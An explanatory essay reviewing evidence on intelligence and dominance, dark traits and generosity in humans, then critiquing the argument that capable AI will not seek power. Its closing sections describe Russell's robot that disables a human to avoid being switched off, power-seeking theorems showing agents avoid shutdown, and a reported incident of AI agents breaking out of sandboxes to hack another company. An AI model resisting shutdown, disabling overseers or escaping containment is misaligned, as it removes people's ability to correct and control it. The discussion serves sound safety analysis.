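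Able trainees seem to have had a stronger tendency to treat others as others treated them. They returned more to generous partners, which pure self-interest can't explain, because returning money earns nothing in a game played once. They were also harder on ungenerous partners, which general kindness can't explain. Treating others this way is usually profitable in everyday life, where people meet again, and the trainees may have kept to the habit in a game where it wasn't.

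Data on the same trainees provide evidence for the long-run interest explanation. Those with higher scores were more patient about money, in both the short and the long run. Their employer charged them for their training but cancelled the debt after a year of service. More than half left before then, and ability was a better predictor of who did than any social, economic or personality measure in the data.

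Some researchers ask instead whether thinking harder makes people more selfish. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies with 17,647 participants, tested the theory that people acting on intuition do what usually benefits them, while people who deliberate do what benefits them in the current situation. If so, deliberation should reduce cooperation when cooperating can't benefit them. The evidence is disputed, because other researchers found no clear effect once they left out one type of experiment. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, which combined eight studies with 5,232 people, found that slower decisions were associated with more cooperation among selfish people and less among prosocial people. Thinking for longer doesn't seem to make everyone more cooperative or everyone more selfish, and there is no strong reason to expect thinking better to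 do so either.

Social value orientation is how much weight people give to their own gains and to other people's. To measure it, researchers might ask someone whether they would rather get 100 points while a stranger gets 50, or have both of them get 85. *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* compared D, the dark factor, with 58 other traits and related measures in a large sample of German adults. Once the researchers accounted for D, none of the others meaningfully improved their predictions of such choices.

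If D is nearly all that matters here, intelligence can affect these choices only to the extent that it is related to D. D seems almost unrelated to intelligence, so even D's fairly strong link with generosity would produce a correlation between intelligence and generosity of less than .01 in either direction. Intelligence could still affect generosity independently of D, which the 58 comparisons can't rule out for a measure of ability.

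### Donations and votes

Millet and Dewitte (2007), among others, found that intelligent people gave more. They suggest that this is because generosity advertises ability. Giving money away is easier for people who can expect to earn it back, so a large gift is a fairly believable sign of ability. PsyBlog's *2 Personality Traits That Indicate High IQ* (2021) quotes their suggestion that unconditional altruism "may serve as a costly signal of general intelligence". If Millet and Dewitte are right, generous people benefit in the long run even when nobody repays them directly. One objection is that good grades and a high salary show ability more clearly, so clever people hardly need to advertise it by giving.

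Real donations are better evidence than small sums in a laboratory, and Sweden has records of them for much of its population. Elinder and Erixson compared the ability-test scores of about 1.2 million men, who were tested at 18 or 19 when they enlisted for compulsory military service, with official records from decades later. The records showed who had made a gift of at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, who had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and whose household owned a car that could run on ethanol, gas, biodiesel or electricity.

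| Behavior | Increase per standard deviation of ability, in percentage points | Relative increase | Approximate correlation with ability | Relative increase when comparing twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 7.1 | 41% | .19 | 26% |
| Voting | 12.8 | 30% | .26 | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 1.7 | 14% | .05 | 13% |

*Increases from Elinder and Erixson's 2023 version. The correlations use the same approximation as those for childhood ability and leadership.*

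The version that Elinder and Erixson published in 2025 reaches the same conclusions, and Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives nearly identical figures of 40%, 31% and 14%. The relative increases sound larger than the correlations because fairly few people do these things. Only about 17% of the men gave to charity, so 7.1 percentage points is large relative to that 17%. Even so, the correlations for giving and voting are larger than nearly all of those between intelligence and the wish for power or the dark traits.

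Able men may be more likely to give and vote because they grew up in families that encouraged both. To check this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins, who usually share parents, a home and a school. The twin with the higher score was still more likely to give and to vote, but the association with giving fell by more than a third and the one with voting by more than half. Income, education and family situation explained little of what remained. The comparison can't rule out every other cause, because many twins differ genetically and the same genes could affect both ability and generosity.

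Long-run self-interest explains these results less well than it explains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because donors get little back from the strangers a charity helps, and one vote almost never decides an election. Charitable giving is probably the best evidence that intelligent people are kinder in some respect.

Each behavior has other possible explanations, however. People vote partly because politics interests them, and they buy unusual cars partly because they like new technology. The donation records also omit small and anonymous gifts, and any help given outside a charity, such as visiting an elderly neighbor every day.

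Elinder and Erixson also compared the ability scores of 581 men with the men's ratings of their own altruism. Men one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher in altruism. This conflicts with Stanek and Ones's result for compassion, which comes from more people and many questionnaires. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (2020) describes another study that found a positive link between intelligence and helping. A strong moral identity, empathy and the ability to take other people's perspective helped explain the link. But the participants reported on their own helpfulness, and taking someone's perspective is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them.

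Intelligent people may also give more without caring more, because they are better at doing what they intend. Two men might be equally sorry for refugees, but one sets up a monthly payment and the other keeps forgetting to give. Yearly gifts of 2,400 kronor were especially common in the Swedish data, and Elinder and Erixson think these were probably monthly payments of 200. This explanation would resemble goal neglect in the prisoner's dilemma, and it would explain how intelligence could be related to donations but not to compassion. Nobody has tested it directly with these data.

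### Cheating

Judging by questionnaires, intelligent people seem about as honest as others. The closest trait to honesty in Stanek and Ones's database is not being manipulative, which is almost unrelated to general mental ability. The dark factor predicts cheating on the private coin toss, but if ability affected cheating only through this factor, the correlation between ability and cheating would again be less than .01.

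Ability could also affect cheating more directly. A clever person may be better at getting away with a lie but also have more to lose by it, and which effect is stronger should depend on the situation. For example, hiding a theft for years takes more skill than misreporting a coin toss, which anyone can do.

That makes the private coin toss useful for comparing the two explanations. Participants know that nobody can catch them, so there are no later consequences to foresee. Intelligent people should lie at least as often as others in this task if they are honest mainly out of long-run interest, but less often if intelligence makes people care more about honesty itself.

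Such a test needs many participants, because the researchers can't identify the individual liars. Suppose that, among people who don't toss two heads, 15% of the more able half and 25% of the less able half say they did. About 36% of the more able half and 44% of the less able half would then report two heads. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need roughly 1,300 people. A study of 200 people would probably not detect it.

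## How sampling and measurement distort these correlations

Most correlations of intelligence with dominance, manipulativeness and kindness are below .15, so even a modest distortion could hide one, double it or reverse its sign. Psychologists often test unrepresentative groups, such as students or prisoners, and usually rely on what people say about themselves. Some of these problems weaken a real correlation, and others can create one where none exists.

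### Range restriction

Suppose that ability makes people slightly keener to lead. At a selective university all the students are fairly able, so ability produces only small differences in keenness between them. Upbringing, temperament and everything else that affects keenness may vary as much as usual. This narrow range of ability, called range restriction, will make the correlation weaker among the students than in the whole population, even though ability has the same effect on each of them.

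If r is the correlation in the population, the correlation in the sample is

r' = ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²)

where u is the sample's standard deviation in ability divided by the population's. The numerator shrinks in proportion to the spread of ability. The denominator is the trait's standard deviation in the sample, relative to the population's, and it shrinks much less because ability accounts for only a small part of the trait's variation. With r = .30 and u = .5, the result is .15/.966, or about .16.

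| True correlation | Observed if u = .9 | Observed if u = .7 | Observed if u = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .09 | .07 | .05 |
| .20 | .18 | .14 | .10 |
| .30 | .27 | .21 | .16 |

In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones expect range restriction to have had little effect on their estimates, because direct selection on ability or personality was possible in only 8% of their samples. They also cite research showing that the way people sort themselves into jobs narrows the spread of ability by about 10% and of personality by about 4%. They may be a little optimistic, since students supply 30% of their correlations and universities select partly on ability. But even if the spread in every sample were only 70% of the population's (u = .7), a correlation of .10 between intelligence and dominance would correspond to a true one of only .14.

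Some researchers do the opposite and leave out the middle of the range. Comparing the most psychopathic quarter of a group with the least psychopathic quarter makes u about 1.36, which would turn a true correlation of .30 into .39. Michels excluded 32 results from similar comparisons because they didn't meet his rules for defining the groups. The average correlation between psychopathy and general intelligence was -.20 in those results, compared with -.075 in his main analysis. Over a quarter of the psychopathy results he kept also came from comparing high and low scorers, so -.075 may be slightly exaggerated.

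Unequal effort can also widen the range of test scores. Stanek and Ones suggest that industrious students may have tried especially hard on the Project Talent tests, while others saw no reason to make an effort. That would have spread out the scores and strengthened their correlation with industriousness.

### Michels's pooled data

Seven research teams gave Michels their original scores for 966 people, with psychopathy measured by the Psychopathy Checklist. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was mostly around -.1 within the separate data sets, but -.32 when he pooled them. If two people are chosen at random, the more intelligent one is also the less psychopathic one about 53% of the time at a correlation of -.1, and about 60% of the time at -.32.

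Michels suggests that range restriction may have weakened the correlations in the separate data sets. By the formula, u must be about .30 to reduce a correlation of -.32 to -.1. The standard deviation of IQ was 13.2 in the pooled data, so it would have to be only about 4 within each data set, with two thirds of the people within four points of their group's average.

Prisoners vary much more than that. *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy*, which was not one of the seven studies, admitted only women with IQs above 75, and the IQs of its 157 prisoners still had a standard deviation of 10.6. The data sets could also have been restricted in psychopathy, in which case IQ would not need to be so restricted. If both spreads were narrower by the same proportion, the standard deviations would need to be roughly 4.4 for the checklist, compared with 8.1 in the pooled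 data, and 7 for IQ, which is still very narrow.

Differences between the groups' averages explain the result more easily. Imagine two equally large groups with no correlation between IQ and psychopathy in either.

| | Average IQ | Standard deviation of IQ | Average checklist score | Standard deviation of checklist score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (invented) | 100 | 11 | 20 | 6.5 | 0 |
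| Group B (invented) | 86 | 11 | 30 | 6.5 | 0 |
| A and B pooled | 93 | 13.0 | 25 | 8.2 | -.33 |
| Michels's pooled data | 93.4 | 13.2 | 25.1 | 8.1 | -.32 |

Pooling the groups creates the correlation because nearly everyone in group B is more psychopathic than the typical member of group A, and most are less intelligent. The invented groups closely reproduce Michels's pooled figures, even though IQ does not predict psychopathy within either group. If the correlation within each group were -.1, smaller differences between the group averages would be enough to reproduce those figures.

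Michels's seven data sets came from very different groups, including women in prison, young inmates of German juvenile prisons and sex offenders in civil commitment. One came from research on an intensive treatment center in Wisconsin whose patients were male youths, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to crime programs. Such groups could easily differ in average IQ and average checklist score, because of age or admission rules, for example. Michels also had to convert some scores from other intelligence tests and from a shorter version of the checklist. A conversion that made one group's IQs five points too low would leave the correlation within that group unchanged but could alter the correlation in the pooled data.

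Averages and spreads for each data set would settle the matter, but Michels doesn't report them. He gives more weight to his meta-analysis of over 100 results than to seven data sets, and cites another study in which correcting for range restriction didn't change the overall findings. The figure of -.32 probably reflects which groups he combined more than the relationship among individuals, so it is a poor reason to think that the usual estimate of -.075 is much too weak.

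### Anecdotes about prominent people

Selecting people for success can produce a strong correlation between two unrelated traits. Suppose ability and ruthlessness are independent, and people become prominent only if their scores on the two, measured in standard deviations from the average, add up to more than 2. About 8% of people qualify. Someone of average ability has to be more ruthless than 98% of the population, but someone two standard deviations above average in ability needs only average ruthlessness. Among the people who qualify, the correlation between ability and ruthlessness is about -.73.

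Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The negative correlation becomes stronger as the group becomes more exclusive. If the total has to exceed 3, only 1.7% of people qualify, and the correlation is about -.80. Luck weakens the correlation. If luck counts as much as either trait and 8% of people still become prominent, the correlation is about -.39.

A reader of biographies in this imaginary world would conclude that brilliant people are gentle and ruthless people are rather dim, because the correlation among prominent people is -.73. Someone who compared prominent people with everybody else would conclude that intelligence and ruthlessness go together, because the average prominent person has an IQ of about 120 and is more ruthless than about 91% of the population. In a group made up half of prominent people and half of people chosen at random, the correlation would be about +.18, even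 though it is 0 in the population as a whole.

Stories about kindly physicists and scheming politicians are therefore almost useless as evidence about intelligence in general. Also, if science rewards ability more and politics rewards ruthlessness more, famous scientists will tend to be cleverer and gentler than famous politicians even if the two traits are unrelated in the population.

Similar problems affect research on experts. Francis Galton believed as early as 1869 that extreme achievement required intense energy and persistence as well as ability (Kell and Wai, 2019, *Right-Tail Range Restriction*). If he was right, a study of high achievers alone could find that the more able ones were less persistent, because people who lacked both ability and persistence never got into the study.

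### Favorable self-descriptions

Most of the evidence on dominance and Machiavellianism comes from self-report questionnaires. Stanek and Ones left out ratings by acquaintances because mixing them with self-ratings would have made the results hard to interpret. Their estimates therefore can't show whether more intelligent people describe themselves more favorably than their acquaintances describe them.

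A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let s be the standard deviation of favorable shading, measured in standard deviations of the true trait, and let f be the correlation between ability and shading. If the shading is unrelated to the trait itself, a true correlation r between ability and a dark trait will appear as

(r - fs) / √(1 + s²)

With f and s both .3, a true correlation of .10 appears as .01, so fairly modest shading could hide a small tendency for intelligent people to be more Machiavellian. A true correlation of .30 is much harder to hide. Even if shading varied half as much as the trait, it would have to correlate with ability at about .56 to reduce the observed correlation to .02.

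Intelligent people don't seem to make themselves look better on every trait, since they don't describe themselves as more compassionate, polite or modest than other people do. But clever job applicants might exaggerate their leadership and play down how manipulative they are, which could raise the correlation between intelligence and dominance and lower the one between intelligence and Machiavellianism.

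Some test makers try to prevent faking by making people choose between equally flattering statements, such as whether they are more outgoing or more open-minded. But Stanek and Ones cite evidence that this format demands more thought and that its scores correlate more strongly with ability. Partly for that reason, they excluded questionnaires made up entirely of such choices.

The Psychopathy Checklist depends less on self-description, and its results don't suggest a large hidden correlation either.

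### Students, prisoners and undetected crime

O'Boyle and colleagues found a positive correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism among students and a negative one among other people. Range restriction can't explain why the signs differ, because it never reverses a correlation. Correcting for it would widen the gap. If students' ability varied 70% as much as the population's, their correlation of .079 would rise to about .11 after correction.

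Berkson's paradox is a better candidate. A university may admit one applicant for her test scores and another for his hard work and strong references. If scheming applicants tend to have worse references, they will need higher test scores to get in. Ability and Machiavellianism would then correlate positively among students even if they were unrelated among all applicants.

Entry requirements for prison studies often exclude the least able people. *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions* admitted only male prisoners with IQs above 70 and a reading level above fourth grade. The women prisoners' IQs had a standard deviation of 10.6, compared with 15 in the general population. That ratio, u, is about .71 and would reduce a true correlation of .30 to about .22.

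The choice of comparison group can distort these correlations more. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* compared offenders with 18 volunteers matched to them on age and intelligence. Matching is sensible for a study of fairness, but it removes any difference in intelligence between the two groups. In the study of women prisoners, the volunteers from outside prison had an average IQ of 116 and the prisoners one of 96. Pooling those prisoners and volunteers would probably produce a strong negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, much of it due to how the researchers recruited the volunteers.

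Police and courts also select people, since intelligent offenders may get caught less often, which would make their psychopathy scores too low. The formula for favorable self-descriptions also applies, with missing convictions in place of flattering answers. If s is .2 and f is .3, undetected crime alone would produce a correlation of about -.06, which is most of the -.075 that Michels found for psychopathy.

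Undetected crime can also push the correlation the other way. If clever people usually avoid prison, those who end up there may be unusually reckless or have committed unusually many crimes, while less able people could be imprisoned after fewer offenses. This would make the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy more positive among prisoners than among all offenders. We can't tell which effect is larger without knowing about the crimes for which nobody was caught.

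### Social class and education

Children from wealthier families tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and they may also grow up more used to giving orders. If class correlated at .3 with intelligence and at .2 with dominance, it would by itself produce a correlation of .3 × .2 = .06 between the two. These values are illustrative, but .06 is more than half of the correlation that Stanek and Ones found. Class probably makes the correlation between intelligence and crime more negative, since poverty goes with lower test scores and more convictions.

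Education is harder to deal with because it is partly a result of ability. If able people stay at school longer and learn there to speak confidently in front of a group, ability would increase their dominance through education, and controlling for education would hide that real effect. Stanek and Ones used only correlations that were not adjusted for other variables, so their estimates include whatever class and education contribute.

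Comparing siblings is a good way to remove the influence of class, and comparing identical twins also removes nearly all genetic differences. When Elinder and Erixson compared twins, the link between ability and charitable giving was more than a third weaker than among all the men, and the link between ability and voting was less than half as strong. Family background is a natural explanation for those reductions.

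Measurement error could account for some of them, however. Twins usually have similar abilities, so random error makes up a larger share of the difference between their scores than of the scores themselves. The reliability of the difference is

(reliability of the test - correlation between twins) / (1 - correlation between twins)

Stanek and Ones report an average reliability of .88 for tests of general mental ability. If twins' scores correlate at .70, the reliability of the difference between their scores is only .60. The association within pairs would then be about a third weaker even if family background had no influence. This measurement error could explain most of the reduction for giving, but not the larger reduction for voting.

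Sibling studies of this size are rare. The large meta-analyses of dominance and the dark traits don't separate differences within families from differences between them, so they don't show how much of each correlation is due to ability itself.

### Why studies disagree

Pooling studies reduces the effect of chance. It does less to reduce a bias that most of the studies share, such as one from relying on questionnaires, because the average will contain it too.

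Chance alone can make similar groups look different. *Personality and intelligence* put the twins from each pair into separate groups and analyzed each group on its own, so the two groups had the same family backgrounds. Among the 186 first twins, IQ correlated at -.20 with self-directedness, meaning purposefulness and a sense of responsibility for one's life. This pattern didn't appear among the second twins, even though a sample of 186 is larger than many in the field.

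Other disagreements are too large to explain by chance. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a correlation of -.24 between ability and agreeableness among 299 Spanish university students, while meta-analyses put it close to zero. In a sample of that size, a correlation typically varies by only about .06 by chance. The students were mostly young women, and the researchers calculated agreeableness by statistically combining many scores, so either the participants or the measure could explain the difference.

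Researchers can also get different answers by choosing different scales. *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence* found that correlations depended substantially on whether researchers used broad or narrow traits, and it offers advice on obtaining larger correlations. Following such advice is reasonable if researchers choose the scales in advance. But if they calculate 20 independent correlations in a sample of 200 and report the largest, it will typically be about .15 even when every true correlation is zero.

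The main meta-analyses are fairly well protected against publication bias, because few of their studies set out to investigate intelligence and personality. Michels also found no sign of it, although he left out unpublished studies.

In O'Boyle and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism fell by about .01 for each additional year in a sample's average age. It was about .09 lower in studies that used a short ability test called the Wonderlic. Student status, age and choice of test often go together, so it can be hard to know which of them explains a disagreement between studies.

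### Very high ability

A correlation describes the whole range of ability, so the few people at the top barely affect it. In a representative sample of 215 people, about five have IQs above 130 and usually nobody has one above 145. If Machiavellianism were unrelated to intelligence up to an IQ of 130 but averaged half a standard deviation higher among people above that point, the overall correlation would be about .03. If the jump came at 145, it would be about .002. A correlation near zero is therefore compatible with quite a large difference between the most intelligent people and everyone else.

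Michels checked his pooled data for a curved relation between psychopathy and IQ and found that a straight line fitted almost as well. But the 966 offenders in the data had an average IQ of 93, and if their scores followed a bell curve, only about three would have scored above 130.

*Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* (Fries, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) studied very able people directly by recruiting 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. It compared them with three large groups who had answered the same personality questions: 9,491 German speakers, 100,318 people who had taken the questionnaire online, and 2,868 students. The Mensa members scored higher on Honesty-Humility than all three groups, by 0.28, 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively, which means they described themselves as more sincere, fairer and less greedy.

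These differences are large. People in the top 2% are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in ability, so if honesty rose steadily with intelligence, it would take a correlation of about .12 to .30 to produce them. But Michels cites research that found Honesty-Humility unrelated to cognitive ability. Either the relation changes near the top, or the Mensa members differ from the other groups in something besides intelligence.

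The Mensa members were older, with an average age of 48, compared with 32, 37 and 21 in the other groups. They differed most in honesty from the students, who were the youngest, and Fries and colleagues accept that age may explain part of the result. The members had also chosen to join Mensa and then to answer a long survey. They scored well below the other groups on extraversion, but a meta-analysis of other gifted people found no such deficit, which suggests that Mensa members may not be typical of very intelligent people. The study gives reason to doubt that the most intelligent people are generally ruthless, but it can't establish that they are unusually honest.

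### Which findings hold up

None of these problems could plausibly hide a strong tendency for intelligent people to be manipulative or narcissistic. Range restriction could reduce a true correlation of .30 to .02 only if the standard deviation of IQ in the samples were about one point. Favorable self-descriptions could hide such a correlation only if they were both common and closely tied to ability. But a true correlation of .05 or even .10 could go unnoticed, so the evidence supports "little or no relation" better than "no relation".

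The correlation of about .10 between intelligence and dominance is reliable as a description of how people answer questionnaires. It remains when the largest sample is removed, and correcting for range restriction would raise it only slightly. We don't know how much of it is due to intelligence itself, because social class could plausibly account for half. The small negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is consistent across many studies, but we can't tell how much of it comes from differences in who gets caught.

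Flattering self-descriptions are less likely to distort findings based on rank or behavior, such as the British data on leadership roles and the Swedish records of donations and votes. Family background may still explain part of both results. Proto and colleagues' experiments recorded real choices, but all the players were students, and other people might play differently.

The link between fluid ability and Machiavellianism is much less certain, since it rests on a few samples and conflicts with results from larger ones. The difference between students and other adults is also much less certain. Claims about people with IQs above 145 have the weakest support, because ordinary samples include almost no one in that range.

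## The argument from clever people to capable machines

The best-known argument that intelligent machines won't want to dominate people comes from Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. LeCun has repeated the argument in interviews ever since. It goes roughly like this:

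1. The most intelligent people are not the ones who want to dominate others.
2. The drive to dominate comes from evolution, which produced it in social species that live in hierarchies.
3. AI systems did not evolve, so they won't have this drive unless somebody builds it in.
4. Nobody sensible would build it in.
5. Capable AI systems will therefore not try to dominate people.

In a 2023 interview with TIME, Yann LeCun said that intelligence was uncorrelated with wanting to take over, and that among people the relation was "quite the opposite, mostly". His first claim is close to what psychologists find, since intelligence correlates with liking to take charge at only about .10. But that correlation is positive, so his second claim is wrong.

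Zador and LeCun also observe that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. This would be true under almost any correlation between intelligence and the desire for power, because the smartest people are rare in nearly every group. If the two correlated at .10 and both followed bell curves, about 2% of the people in the top 1% for desire for power would also be in the top 1% for intelligence. At a correlation of .50, much higher than psychologists have found, the figure would still be only about 13%. Single examples are even less informative. LeCun gives the example of Albert Einstein, who was neither rich nor powerful, and Belshaw repeats it in *AI, domination, and moral character*.

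Still, the first step is roughly right, and many people who worry about AI would accept it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He and LeCun therefore agree that making a system more intelligent doesn't by itself make it want to rule. They disagree about the conclusion, which follows only if a system with no drive to dominate has no other reason to seek power. Zador and LeCun leave that premise unstated.

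### Why a human correlation may not hold for machines

A correlation describes a particular population and depends on how its members came to differ. For example, people who are quick at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, because the same brains and schools produce both skills. A pocket calculator has neither a brain nor schooling, so it can be faster at arithmetic than anyone and have no vocabulary at all.

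The weak correlation between intelligence and wanting power also comes from comparing people who have a lot in common. Nearly all people have the same brain structures and basic drives, and spend years depending on adults who teach them how to treat others. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's image of a map of possible minds, on which all of humanity fits inside one tiny circle. AI systems could be far from that circle, although training on human writing may bring language models closer to it.

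A correlation near zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. The clever accountant, for example, can hide a theft better but has more to lose. An AI system that kept the accounts might be just as good at hiding a theft, but it would have no salary and couldn't go to prison. If ability makes dishonesty easier for machines without giving them more to lose, it could be strongly related to dishonesty in machines even if the two are unrelated in people.

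Finally, even conclusive evidence that more capable AI systems are no more power-seeking than simpler ones would not show how strongly AI systems seek power on average. If every system sought power to the same extreme degree, capability and power-seeking would still be uncorrelated.

### Extrapolating beyond the human range

Researchers have measured how intelligence relates to dominance motivation and Machiavellianism only within the human range of ability. Even if the same relation held in AI systems, we couldn't use it to predict the behavior of a system far more capable than any person.

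An IQ score expresses how rare a performance is among people, so the scale has a practical upper limit. About one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160, and an IQ above 200 would occur in about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. It is hard to say what a higher score would mean, even for a person. An AI system may also be far better than any human at one task and worse than most at another, so no single score would describe it well.

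Even if we could place a system on the scale, we wouldn't know the shape of the relation. Let x be ability in standard deviations above the human average, and suppose that the expected dominance score is

.10x + cx²

where c is a small number that bends the line up or down. The table compares three values of c.

| Value of c | Expected dominance at x = 2 (IQ 130) | At x = 10 | At x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
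| 0 (straight line) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| .005 (bends up) | 0.22 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| -.005 (bends down) | 0.18 | 0.5 | -1.5 |

*Dominance in standard deviations above the human average. The curves are invented.*

Among people, the three lines are almost identical. Even if all 64,083 people behind Stanek and Ones's estimate of .10 had taken the same tests, an estimate of c would typically be off by about .003 by chance, so researchers would probably miss a true value of .005. But at x = 30, the predictions range from unusually submissive to more domineering than anyone who has ever lived.

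The hopeful version of this inference, that very capable machines will be kind because intelligent people are more generous or cooperative, has the same problem. The share of men who give to charity rises with ability among the Swedish men Elinder and Erixson studied, but the trend can't continue in a straight line to 12 standard deviations above average, because 102% of men would then give to charity.

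A better reason to doubt the hopeful inference is that the cooperation researchers observed depended on the players' circumstances. In Proto and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheated risked losing his partner's cooperation in later rounds. If he could have cheated and still earned the full 48 units for cooperation in every later round, he would have earned more by cheating, however likely another round was. A system that no longer needed people's cooperation would be in that position, and long-run self-interest would give it no reason to be nice.

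### Power as a means

The main reply to Zador and LeCun is that a system with no drive to dominate can still have a reason to seek power, because power, like money, helps with many other goals. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange about their article in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point to them.

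Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere. The robot would press it because it can't deliver coffee once it is switched off, not because it has a survival instinct or enjoys power.

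Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to add safeguards to the robot's objective. We can put both replies into Russell's example. Suppose that:

- delivering the coffee is worth V to the robot;
- the human will switch it off with probability ε (epsilon) if it does nothing;
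- an attempt to disable the human fails with probability q, and the robot then delivers no coffee;
- the designers have built in a penalty c for making the attempt.

The robot does better by disabling the human if (1 - q)V - c is greater than (1 - ε)V, or in other words if

c < (ε - q)V

Russell, Zador and LeCun are each right about their own case. Russell's robot faces no risk and no penalty, so any positive ε is enough. Zador assumes that q is large, and LeCun assumes that c is large.

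The inequality also shows why capability matters. Suppose the human interferes once in 100 deliveries. A clumsy robot whose attempts to disable him fail half the time should leave him alone even without a penalty. A more capable robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts should disable him unless the penalty is worth at least .009V. Both robots have the same goal, and neither likes dominating people more than the other. The penalty also has to grow with the value of the task, so a penalty large enough for a coffee delivery could be far too small for a billion-dollar contract.

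LeCun also answered that the robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That works for errands, but another participant in the exchange gave the example of making as much money as possible on the stock market, a task that is never finished. LeCun also suggested building a second machine to neutralize the first, and adding new terms to the objective when problems appear. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as support for his own view, because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective and only found out later.

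The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the exchange came down to whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that Zador and LeCun seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell did not. The psychology of clever people has little bearing on that disagreement, which is about engineering and acceptable risk.

LeCun's later statements also rely more on engineering than on psychology. Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes his prediction that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". This goes further than saying that machines will lack a drive to dominate, because somebody has to build the submissive drive correctly. LeCun told TIME that making AI safe was "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", though he was confident that people could solve it.

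LeCun's view has not changed much. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Better sandboxes might have prevented the incident, but on his own account the agents broke into another company's systems without anyone having given them a drive to dominate, which is very close to Russell's point.

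### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a general result on whether most goals give a machine reasons to seek power, since one example with a convenient button can't show that they do. They used Markov decision processes, simple models of an agent in an environment. The environment has several possible states, the agent's actions move it from one to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

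Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state is

(1 - γ)/γ × the average of [V - R]

where R is the reward of the current state, V is the most total reward the agent can get starting from there, and γ (gamma) is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The average covers many possible reward functions. The formula leaves out R because the agent can't change where it already is.

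Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, it will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The theorems show that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep such options open. "Most" here means most of the versions you get by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up in ten states, one of which is being switched off, and all ten have different rewards. Being switched off has the highest reward in only one tenth of the shuffled versions. In the rest, an agent that maximizes its long-run average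 reward would avoid being switched off.

Turner and colleagues also apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghosts, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

This result counters the unstated premise in Zador and LeCun's argument, because surviving is usually optimal for these agents even though no one gave them a survival instinct. The result has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues point out. It applies to optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe, and the researchers don't know when such agents would take power from others. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result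 to agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing some setting can redirect them toward different outcomes. It doesn't cover a rule that always picks the same option whatever the setting.

### Objections to the theorems

Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly says that he could use the money from robbing a bank, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that machines will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

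Thorstad also doubts that we can predict an agent's behavior by counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep in various ways. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there and never coming back. Hardly anyone would conclude that we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard all those sheep-counting states as much the same, then we can't predict what it will do from the number of states, which also weakens the original argument about being switched off.

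His other example is helping an old lady across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of shuffling a person's values would favor harming her. But a decent person isn't decent by luck, because his upbringing shaped his values, and training similarly shapes a machine's goals rather than setting them at random. Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard.

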